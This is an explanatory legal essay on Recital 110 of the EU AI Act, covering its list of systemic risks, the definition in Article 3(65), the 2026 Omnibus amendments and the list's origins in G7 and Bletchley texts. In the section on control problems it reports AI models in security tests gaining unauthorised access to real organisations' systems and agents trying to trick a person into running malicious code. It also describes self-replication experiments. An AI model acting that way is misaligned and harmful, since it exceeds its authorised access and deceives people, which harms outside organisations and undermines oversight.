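# Recital 110 of the EU AI Act: its list of systemic risks and its weight in interpretation

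## What Recital 110 is and which binding rules it explains

Recital 110 is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the 2024 law that sets common rules for AI across the EU. It gives examples of "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The recital has three long sentences, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. The first and third contain the examples (the "catalogue"), which range from major accidents and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to models that copy themselves.

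Recital 110 raises the practical question of whether the provider of a model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must assess and mitigate every risk the recital lists.

Article 55 of the Act imposes the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Article 3(65) defines what a systemic risk is. A provider therefore has to deal with a risk listed in Recital 110 if the risk meets that definition and the provider's model belongs to the class that Article 55 regulates, not merely because the recital lists it. The list can help a reader work out what the definition covers. How much it may help is a difficult question that depends first on what sort of text a recital is.

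### How an EU regulation is built

The AI Act has the same layout as other EU regulations. Its preamble opens with short lines beginning "Having regard to", which give the treaty article on which the law is based and the steps that led to its adoption. The recitals follow the word "Whereas" and give the legislature's reasons. The articles come next, followed by annexes containing lists, criteria and technical detail. Only the articles and annexes, called the enacting terms, are binding.

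Recitals can take up many pages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, has 47 recitals that fill pages 3 to 40 of the final text, before the first article on page 41.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based and to refer to any proposals, opinions and similar steps that the treaties demand. The recitals state the reasons, and the "Having regard to" lines contain the references. This is why the Omnibus opens by citing the Commission's proposal and the opinions of the European Central Bank and two advisory committees. The reasons show the people affected by a law why the legislature acted, and a court can examine them when someone challenges the law. If the reasons are missing or inadequate,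 the court can annul the act.

A recital therefore has a legal function, but it does not create duties, and the drafting reflects this. Providers "should" assess and mitigate possible systemic risks under Recital 115, but "shall" do so under Article 55. Recital 110 is softer still and says that general-purpose AI models "could pose" the risks it lists.

Recital 110 does not refer to any particular article, but its subject is the term "systemic risks", so it is most naturally read as explaining the definition of that term in Article 3(65) and, through the definition, every article that uses it. The order of the recitals that follow supports this reading. Recital 111 covers the classification of models, Recital 112 covers notification to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models), Recital 115 covers providers' duties and Recital 116 covers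 codes of practice. Articles 51 to 56 deal with these subjects in the same order.

### The definition in Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the Act's definitions, and two of them combine here. Point 2 defines "risk" in general as the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. Point 65 then adds three conditions that make a risk systemic:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
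2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Nothing in the wording makes these conditions alternatives, so a risk has to meet all of them.

For the condition about capabilities, Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This threshold rises as the best models improve, and a capability that only the leading models had in 2024 may be common two years later.

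The word "specific" is harder, because the Act does not define it. On a narrow reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if nothing else can produce it, which would exclude any harm that a weaker model or ordinary software can also cause. On a broader reading, it is enough that those capabilities make the risk distinctly greater. Whether a good part of the catalogue counts as systemic risk depends on which reading is correct. The legislature wrote in Recital 111 that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which supports a causal link between capability and risk but leaves open whether the link must be exclusive.

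In the definition's market condition, the phrase "due to" occurs twice, and both times it depends on the impact on the Union market. Harm to public health, for instance, is therefore a cause of the market impact, not an alternative to it. Read literally, the definition requires a significant market effect even where the danger is an epidemic. In practice this is probably a low hurdle, since a harm on that scale would also disrupt trade. One reason for the phrasing is that it fits the AI Act's main legal basis, Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market.

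In the same condition, "their reach" has to mean the reach of the models, or of their capabilities, because the word "risk" is singular. The negative effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the condition can be met before any harm happens. That phrase also occurs twice in Recital 110, which is good evidence that the recital's list illustrates this part of the definition.

The value chain runs from the company that develops a model, through the businesses that build it into their products, to the organisations and people who use those products. A flaw in one widely used model can propagate along this chain into thousands of products at once. The definition requires only that such propagation be possible.

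### What depends on the definition

The definition is obscure, and this matters in practice because several other provisions depend on it, one of which leads to fines.

Article 51 determines which models carry the extra duties. A model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. According to Recital 111, this total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run.

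This test does not mention the catalogue. A small model could worsen a risk listed in Recital 110, and its provider would still have no obligations under Article 55 unless the model had high-impact capabilities or the Commission had designated it. The meaning of systemic risk can still matter at this stage, because a provider seeking an exception has to argue about what a systemic risk is. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the AI Office within two weeks but, as Recital 112 explains, should be able to show that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks" because of its specific characteristics.

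Article 51 also differs from Recital 111, so the two need to be read separately. Under the recital, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach. Under Article 51, reach matters only through a decision of the Commission, which must apply the criteria in Annex XIII. The provider of a widely used model without high-impact capabilities therefore has no duties under Article 55 until the Commission takes that decision.

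Once a model is in the class, Article 55 applies. Article 55(1)(b) obliges the provider to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they arise from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Article 55(1)(a) also requires the provider to evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks. This evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A broad reading of the definition therefore expands both the testing and the risk assessment. The remaining duties in Article 55(1) concern serious incident reporting and the model's cybersecurity.

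Article 56 deals with codes of practice, which translate these duties into concrete steps. Under paragraph 2(d), the codes should cover measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, in proportion to the severity and probability of each risk. Under paragraph 2(c), they should also cover the identification of "the type and nature of the systemic risks". Recital 116 repeats that phrase to describe the "risk taxonomy" that codes of practice should help to establish.

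The list's place in the preamble affects its legal standing. The legislature could have put a list of systemic risks in an article or annex, where it would have bound providers, but it gave only examples in the preamble and left classifying the risks to codes of practice. The resulting Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. A provider who follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

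Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above EUR 500 million. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made in a code of practice.

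A provider cannot infringe Recital 110, because the recital contains no obligation. To fine a company for ignoring the risk of self-replication, for example, the Commission would have to find a breach of Article 55 and explain why self-replication meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). It could cite the recital in that explanation.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the first large revision of the Act. Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of it concerns other matters, such as later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems and a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

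The legislature left the rules on systemic risk almost unchanged. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies, but it did not change points 63 to 65. It also left Articles 51, 55 and 101 as they were.

The Omnibus changed Article 56(6) by removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure for carrying out a law. Such approval would have given the code "general validity within the Union". Parliament and Council explained in recital 41 of the new regulation that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and following one creates no presumption that a provider complies with the law. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may still lay down common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.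 Unless it does so, a code's list of systemic risks remains voluntary, like the rest of the code.

Recital 110 also remains as the legislature wrote it in 2024. An amending act has its own recitals, which give the reasons for the amendments, and it normally leaves the older act's recitals unchanged because they record why the legislature acted at the time. None of the 47 recitals in the Omnibus revises Recital 110's list of systemic risks. Two sets of recitals now accompany the AI Act, both numbered from 1, so a reference to "recital 41" needs to name the regulation.

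The list in Recital 110 also becomes outdated. Its third sentence reports what international approaches "have so far identified", which means up to 2024. The Commission can amend the computing threshold in Article 51 by delegated act as technology develops, but the legislature provided no comparable way to update the recital's examples. A risk that experts recognised only in 2026 is missing from the list because of timing, so its absence is not evidence that it falls outside the definition of systemic risk.

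Providers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission could not enforce them until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. These include the power to issue fines and to restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

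Article 101(5) gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so the judges may cancel, reduce or increase them. A company would normally sue in the General Court and could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A provider that disputed whether a risk was systemic could ask the judges to interpret Article 3(65), and both sides would probably cite Recital 110. No case over a fine can predate August 2026, when the power to fine began. A dispute over the Commission's designation of a model, or a question from a national court, could also bring the recital before the EU's judges.

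## What the recital lists, item by item

The first sentence of Recital 110 gives three groups of examples and the third lists eight items, counting by the semicolons in the text on the European Commission's page. The second sentence describes what makes systemic risks larger or smaller. The third sentence takes up more than half of the text and is the most uneven part because it mixes harms to people with model capabilities.

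### The first sentence: harms

The list opens with "major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences to public health and safety". These are all outcomes, and the legislature did not specify how a model would cause them. An explosion at a chemical plant would fit whether a saboteur had planned it with a model's help or an operator had followed a model's bad advice. The recital does not define "critical sectors", but the term normally covers sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health care.

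The word "serious" applies only to the consequences for health and safety. For accidents and disruptions, the recital refers to "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", with no minimum size. Read alone, this wording would make a one-hour failure of a railway's control system a systemic risk, but the binding definition in Article 3(65) requires a significant impact.

The recital next lists negative effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security". The obvious threat to democratic processes is interference with an election. Public security usually means the safety of the state and its institutions. Economic security usually means protecting an economy against shocks and hostile pressure, such as the sudden loss of an essential supplier. The definition in Article 3(65) names only public security, so the other two interests would normally have to come under its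 phrase "society as a whole". The definition also includes fundamental rights, a phrase that does not appear in Recital 110, although the recital mentions "human rights" once, near the end.

The sentence ends with "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Illegal content breaks a law, as images of child sexual abuse do. False content is often lawful, and it need not be intended to deceive. A false medical claim that a model generates and thousands of users repeat would qualify. Whether discriminatory content is lawful depends on the country and the context. Dissemination means spreading, so a false text that only one user reads falls outside the phrase.

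The words about negative effects do not apply to this last group, so read literally, spreading the content is enough, even if it hurts nobody. That reading fits badly with an Act that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and anyone relying on this item would still have to show what harm the content could do.

### The second sentence: what raises or shapes the risk

Systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", meaning what a model can do and how many people and businesses use it. The other factors in the sentence can raise or lower the risk.

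Reliability is how consistently a model works as intended, fairness is whether it treats groups of people equally, and security is how well it resists attacks, including attempts to steal a copy of it. Autonomy is how much the model does without human approval. Tools are outside software the model can operate, such as a web browser or an email account. Modalities are kinds of input and output, such as text, images and sound, and a model that combines them can produce a video of a real person with a matching voice. "Conditions of misuse" is vague, but presumably refers to circumstances that make misuse easier or more likely.

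The *release strategy* and the *removal of guardrails* are closely connected. A company can offer a model only through its own website, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, once the weights are published the developer cannot recall the model, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and they can run it where nobody monitors them. Two models with the same capabilities can therefore pose quite different risks depending on how they are released.

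These factors correspond better to the "sources" of systemic risk that providers must assess under Article 55(1)(b), since none of them is a risk in itself. A provider can use the sentence as a list of questions to ask about its model.

The verb "increase" has attracted legal interest because it describes systemic risk as a matter of degree. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) cite it in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* to support the broader reading of "specific" in Article 3(65), under which the most advanced models need only make a risk significantly greater. The recital supports this reading only in part, because it also ties risk to reach, and a model can gain users without becoming more capable.

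The link between risk and capability is also too simple as a statement of fact and is best read as a general tendency. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, which would reduce accidents caused by unreliability, at least until people trust it with more dangerous work.

### The third sentence: eight concerns from international work

The first item joins two opposite situations. In "potential intentional misuse", a person wants to do harm and the model helps. In "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the model does something that its developer or user did not intend. In AI research, alignment means the match between a model's behaviour and what people want from it. The phrase about alignment makes little sense if applied to misuse, though the grammar allows it, because a model that helps a fraudster is following its user's intent.

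Misuse is already common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents the use of general-purpose AI in scams, blackmail and fraud, and in cyberattacks by criminal and state-associated groups. The recital doesn't limit "misuse" by scale or subject, so the term overlaps with several later items. For example, someone who uses a model to develop a weapon or run a disinformation campaign is also misusing it.

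The recital's wording on control does not cover every kind of loss of control. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, distinguished active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight. For example, in a passive case, an agency might approve thousands of automated decisions a day because its staff have no time to check them. If the model is following its instructions, it is hard to call this a problem of alignment with human intent, so the recital's phrase may not cover it. The phrase also does not cover a system that someone deliberately designs to be uncontrollable, although that would count as misuse.

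The third sentence has no item for ordinary mistakes, such as a model giving a wrong dose because it misread a table. Such a model has failed at its task, but no one has lost control of it. Reliability appears only among the factors in the second sentence, and damage from such mistakes would have to come under accidents or public health in the first.

Several incidents in 2026 show what an unintended control problem can look like. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the models' task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test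 runs, and two of the organisations had not noticed the activity.

Nobody at Anthropic wanted to attack outsiders, so this was not misuse. It was also less than a full loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", since Chan reported no difficulty in stopping the models. The recital uses the broader word "issues", which can cover both a full loss of control and a lesser event like this one.

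The next item is CBRN risks. Its example is "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", meaning that a model could give non-specialists knowledge or skills they would otherwise lack. Because this is only an example, the item can also cover accidents and models that make an expert's weapon more destructive. It does not cover conventional explosives or firearms. The item's phrase "design acquisition" seems to be missing a comma, since design and acquisition are separate steps towards a weapon.

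The evidence on CBRN risks mostly concerns what models might enable. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports an expert consensus that biological misuse requires less expertise as models improve. It is harder to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds people back.

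One dispute is whether this item also helps to bring specialised scientific models within the Act. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it does for ESM3, a model that works with proteins, because the wording about weapons shows that the legislature had more than models of human language in mind. The argument is reasonable but limited. Recital 110 is about general-purpose AI models, so a biological model first has to qualify as general-purpose, and the danger of its output does not determine whether it does.

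After naming a type of danger, the recital names a type of skill, "offensive cyber capabilities". Its examples are discovering a vulnerability, exploiting it, and using it in an actual operation. (A word is also missing here, as "the ways in vulnerability discovery" should presumably read "the ways in which".) In one competition mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to find weaknesses before criminals do. Attacks on the model itself, such as the theft of its weights, fall under "model security" in the second sentence, not under this item.

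"Interaction and tool use" covers the risks of a model that can act on the world outside a conversation. The two examples are controlling physical systems and interfering with critical infrastructure. The main difference from the cyber item is that a model may do either without hacking anything. For example, a water company that connects a model to its pumps creates the risk that the model will use its legitimate access to make a dangerous adjustment.

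The text does not specify whether "interaction" is with users, other software or other AI models. Hacker and colleagues list interactions among several AI agents as a risk that falls outside current legal definitions, but the recital's term is broad enough to include them. Tool use can also cause problems when no machinery is involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found agents taking unauthorised actions in tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

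The item on self-replication covers both a model copying itself and a model training another model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) explains that copying the file with a model's weights takes few resources and is exact. Training another model takes more resources and passes on small errors, which makes a form of evolution possible.

Hintze tested this with very small language models. In one line of descent over three generations, each model produced 20 offspring, of which 14 or 15 were exact copies. None of the altered ones reproduced, because nearly any change broke the program. When the program also contained text with no function, a harmless change to that text passed to later generations. Five of nine leading models wrote such a replicator when asked. However, according to Hintze, it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large language model to reproduce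 by teaching its offspring.

These experiments also show why self-replication is different from a control problem. The models copied themselves because a researcher had asked them to, in a closed environment with no network access. Copying becomes dangerous mainly when nobody authorised it, since switching off one copy does not stop the others. The recital does not limit the risk to unauthorised copying. Read literally, "training other models" includes the routine use of a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The item also omits models that improve themselves without making a copy, and theft of the weights by a person.

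"Harmful bias and discrimination" overlaps with "discriminatory content" in the first sentence but also covers decisions, such as a model's ranking of job applicants. Hacker and colleagues describe how the biased output of one leading language model could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at once, because all three would depend on that model. Only this item refers to risks to "individuals". That word fits awkwardly with "systemic", though a bias that affects one applicant at a time can still affect a great many. Errors that affect every group equally fall outside this item.

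Disinformation and privacy share an item although they have little in common. Disinformation usually means falsehood spread to deceive, which is narrower than the "false" content in the recital's first sentence, and "facilitation" implies that a model helps with the campaign. The item does not cover persuasion that relies on true statements, even if it is manipulative. This gap matters because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, in experiments, AI-generated content can match human writing at changing people's beliefs, and such content need not be false.

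On privacy, Hacker and colleagues discuss the intimate images that xAI's model Grok produced at scale on the social network X without the consent of the people shown. Such images can do harm without deceiving anyone. The item ends with the words "with threats to democratic values and human rights", which probably limit it to serious cases, though any substantial invasion of privacy already affects a human right.

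The last item is the risk that one event "could lead to a chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, "domain activity" or community. "Domain activity" is probably a clumsy way of writing "field of activity". The words "up to" describe how far the damage could extend, so they do not set a minimum. This item is the closest in the recital to what economists mean by systemic risk in banking crises, where one bank's failure causes losses at the next.

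A chain reaction also differs from many failures with one cause. If hundreds of services rely on the same model and it stops working, they all fail together, but none causes another to fail. A chain reaction could start if several investment firms used similar models and all sold the same shares at the first bad news. The falling price could then force other investors to sell, and their sales would push it down further. Hacker and colleagues cite this kind of herding as one way AI could make markets more volatile.

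### Why the items differ in kind

The table sorts the examples in the recital's first and third sentences by what each one mainly describes, and lists what each would still need to be a complete description of a risk.

| Item | Kind | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents, disrupted sectors, damage to health and safety | Harm | How a model would cause it |
| Damage to democratic processes, public and economic security | Harm | How a model would cause it |
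| Dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content | Cause | Who suffers, and how badly |
| Intentional misuse | Cause | The user's aim and the damage |
| Unintended control problems | Model behaviour | What the model does and the damage |
| CBRN risks | Harm | Who gains the ability, and what still stops them |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | An attacker, a target and the damage |
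| Interaction and tool use | Capability | The connected system and what goes wrong |
| Self-replication and training other models | Model behaviour | What the copies or new models then do |
| Bias and discrimination | Harm | Which decisions the model affects, and how many |
| Disinformation | Cause | The audience and the effect on it |
| Harm to privacy | Harm | How the model causes it, and to how many people |
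| Chain reaction | Way of spreading | The first event and the damage |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Bias, for instance, is a property of a model, while discrimination is its effect on people. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice separates the two, listing discriminatory bias among a model's tendencies and non-discrimination among the interests at risk. It also separates capabilities from types of harm and treats "compounding or cascading" as a possible characteristic of a risk.

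These differences matter when someone asks whether an item is a systemic risk. One can estimate the probability and severity of a power cut, but a capability has neither until someone specifies what would happen. The question "Is self-replication a systemic risk?" therefore can't be answered as it stands. One could instead ask whether a particular model might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and, if so, how likely the copies would be to disrupt a service that many people depend on.

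The items that name harms don't state what would cause them. A major accident is clearly serious, but a provider has to assess one only if its model could contribute to it. A provider that assessed the items one by one would treat "major accidents" as too vague to test and "offensive cyber capabilities" as a test score, and might never consider whether those capabilities could contribute to a major accident.

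Such an assessment would also count some risks more than once. Anthropic's incidents involved a control problem, offensive cyber capabilities and the use of tools, but each was a single sequence of events. Conversely, one item can contain many risks. A poisoned water supply and a stolen radioactive source have almost nothing in common except the CBRN label, and a provider would need different tests and safeguards for each.

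### The linking words

The recital opens with the statement that general-purpose AI models "could pose" systemic risks, which establishes only that such risks are possible. The statement covers these models as a class, including those whose providers have no duties under Article 55. A provider can therefore accept the whole list and still argue that its own model poses none of the risks on it.

The phrase "include, but are not limited to" makes the list in the first sentence non-exhaustive. The word "include" gives some support for treating a listed harm as the kind the legislature had in mind, but "not limited to" means that readers cannot conclude a harm is excluded because it is unlisted.

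The "should" in "should be understood to" is the usual verb in recitals, although it reads like an instruction. Normally an article then lays down the matching rule, as in the model text on delegated acts in the EU institutions' joint drafting handbook of October 2023. Here no article states that systemic risk increases with capability and reach, so the phrase tells readers how to think about the concept. In the same sentence, the legislature stated as fact that risks "can arise" throughout a model's life and "are influenced by" other factors.

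"In particular" connects the third sentence to the general statements before it, and the natural reading is that the eight concerns are examples of systemic risk that deserve emphasis. Yet the main verb is weaker than in the first sentence, where systemic risks "include" certain harms. In the third, international approaches have "identified the need to pay attention to" certain risks. This is a report of what others had concluded, and paying attention to a risk is much weaker than classifying it as systemic.

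This gives the examples unequal weight. It would be hard to argue that damage to democratic processes is not the kind of harm that can be systemic, because the legislature plainly included it. The training of other models is more open to argument, because the legislature mentioned it only as a matter that deserved attention. But the legislature repeated these concerns in a paragraph about systemic risk, which suggests it thought them relevant. The words "so far" date the list and imply that further work would add to it.

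### What the list omits

Environmental damage is the most conspicuous omission. The recital does not mention the electricity and water that data centres consume, and it covers pollution that a model might help to cause only if the pollution amounts to a major accident or harms public health. The European Commission's Code of Practice names the environment among the examples that providers should consider, along with non-human welfare, public mental health and the concentration of power. None of these four appears in Recital 110 by name.

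The recital also doesn't mention mass job loss. "Economic security" might cover it, but only if the phrase includes the security of workers' incomes, and nothing else in the recital supports that reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks from the widespread use of AI across society, and notes in a footnote that the EU uses the term differently. The report's category of that name mainly covers effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI. Neither subject appears in the recital, which gives prominence to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, all of which the report classes as malicious use or malfunctions.

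One possible justification is that job losses would build up gradually through many employers' decisions, which makes them hard to trace to one model. The evidence was also thin. The report found no effect on overall employment in early studies, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* likewise rates the current harm from changes in employment, education and social cognition as limited but accumulating. Slow harm can still be large, but anyone who wanted to include mass unemployment would have to make the case from Article 3(65), with little support from the recital.

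Recital 110 does not mention the protection of minors or gender-based violence. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and also uses the term "systemic risk", mentions both. The recital's wording on privacy still covers the Grok images, as does its wording on illegal content where the images are unlawful.

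## Where the wording came from

The EU's drafters took most of the third sentence of Recital 110 from two earlier documents. Seven of its eight items come, in the same order, from a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued on 30 October 2023. The other item, on misuse and control, comes from the declaration that governments adopted at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. These origins explain several oddities in the list, and providers can cite them to argue for a narrow reading.

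### One list in three versions

The G7's list was itself modelled on voluntary promises that several AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. The promises are set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and include adversarial testing, or "red-teaming", of new models more powerful than any then available. In designing these tests, the companies would "give significant attention to" five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The White House also said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

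The G7 had begun talks on generative AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2023. For developers, the talks produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, dates the code to 30 October (*Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, 2023). The first of the code's eleven "actions" concerns finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, and it includes seven risks that companies should consider when they design tests.

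| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | Same as the G7 |
| Cyber | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" |
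| Tool use | "capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as the G7 |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same as the G7 |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "give rise to harmful bias and discrimination" | Same as the G7 |
| Democracy and privacy | Not in the list | "facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Same as the G7 |
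| Chain reaction | Not in the list | "could lead to a chain reaction" | Same as the G7 |

The recital's wording is too close to the G7 code's to be a coincidence. The 31-word item on chain reactions is identical in both, including the clumsy phrase "domain activity".

A missing comma is even better evidence that the wording was copied. The companies had promised the White House that they would consider how AI might help with the "design, acquisition" of weapons. The G7 code omitted the comma, leaving "design acquisition", and the EU's drafters copied the mistake. The error appears both in the copy of the code on the Japanese foreign ministry's website and in AGORA's slightly different copy. Readers therefore don't need to look for a special legal meaning in the phrase.

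The Council of the European Union's French text of the Act lists three activities, "la mise au point, l'acquisition ou l'utilisation d'armes" (developing, acquiring or using weapons). Its German text lists four, "Entwicklung, Gestaltung, Erwerb oder Nutzung" (development, design, acquisition or use), and includes the comma after "design" that is missing from the English. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a court could not simply prefer the English one. The difference hardly matters here, since developing a weapon normally includes designing it.

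The EU drafters introduced the omission in the cyber item. The G7 had written of "the ways in which systems can enable" the discovery of vulnerabilities, and the drafters dropped "which" when they made the clause passive.

### The phrase from Bletchley

The first concern in the recital's third sentence is "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same 14 words appear in the UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed to.

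The governments at Bletchley used the phrase differently. They named misuse and problems of control as two ways the most capable models might cause substantial harm. They were especially concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they named disinformation as a risk that AI could amplify. Misuse and control were thus general causes that might operate in each of these other areas.

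The EU's drafters added these general causes to the top of a list that already contained cyber capabilities, CBRN risks and disinformation. This is why "misuse" overlaps with so many later items, and why one item covers both a criminal using a helpful model and a model that nobody can control.

The declaration may have influenced the enacting terms too. It describes frontier AI partly as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities in very similar terms, and that definition was in the Council's draft by the end of November 2023. The similarity suggests borrowing, but it is weaker evidence than a match of 14 identical words.

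### What the EU's drafters changed

Recital 110 leaves out the G7's statement that cyber skills can also serve defenders and that a developer may therefore have good reason to build them into a system. The White House commitments included the same statement. A provider whose model finds vulnerabilities for defenders can still rely on that use when it assesses how probable and severe the harm is, but the recital gives it no direct support.

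They also dropped a reference to "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, from the item on weapons. This changes little, because the G7 had mentioned such groups only as an example and the recital's wording covers anyone for whom a model makes a weapon easier to obtain.

More importantly, the recital also omits the "violation of applicable legal frameworks, including on privacy and data protection", which the G7 included in its item on bias. If the recital had kept this phrase, the AI Office could have cited it whenever a model breached data protection law, although other authorities enforce that law. Without it, the recital's list mentions illegality only in connection with the spread of illegal content.

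The EU's drafters also rearranged some items, which affected their meaning. In the G7 code, tool use comes under "Risks to health and/or Safety". The drafters removed that heading, so an example of a danger to people became a capability listed on its own. The G7 had also mentioned societal risks "as well as risks to individuals and communities". The drafters compressed this into bias "with risks to individuals, communities or societies", which is how a paragraph on systemic risk came to mention individuals.

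The item on disinformation and privacy changed the most. The G7's category was "Threats to democratic values and human rights", with disinformation and harm to privacy as examples. The recital puts the examples first, followed by "with threats to democratic values and human rights". Read alone, those final words seem to limit the item to serious cases. The G7 version makes it more likely that the drafters were only condensing a heading and its examples, not adding a condition. The German version keeps "with", but the French has "par des menaces" (*by* threats), as if threats to democracy caused the harm to privacy.

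The recital's first sentence has no close counterpart in the G7 list and is more like the list of systemic risks in the Digital Services Act.

### How the passage entered the AI Act

Negotiators added the category of systemic risk late in the process. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the Commission's April 2021 proposal would have required suppliers of pre-trained models to do little more than cooperate with the companies that built AI systems. Parliament later proposed duties for developers of foundation models, while the Council preferred rules for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2023, had to find a compromise.

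Its draft of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defined systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, "with the potential to cause serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and society as a whole. A model could enter the regulated class through its capabilities or its reach. The law would presume sufficient reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model.

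The whole passage appears eight days later in a leaked negotiating text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name dates it to 6 December. It is directly below the definition of systemic risk, under the heading "Clarifying recital – systemic risk". It already has all eight concerns in their final order, along with "design acquisition" and the broken cyber clause. Since the passage repeats the Bletchley Declaration, the drafters must have written it in the five weeks before 6 December, unless they had seen the declaration in draft.

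It is uncertain who wrote the wording. The Commission is the most likely candidate, because the leaked text marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", and Kutterer reports that unpublished Commission proposals guided the final deal. The Commission also knew the G7's work first-hand. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes the EU as a "non-enumerated" member of the G7 whose Commission president takes part in the leaders' summits.

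The leaked version also contains the phrase "international approaches such have so far identified". The stray "such" may be left over from "such as", followed by the names of the documents. If so, the drafters at one point meant to name their sources and then took the names out.

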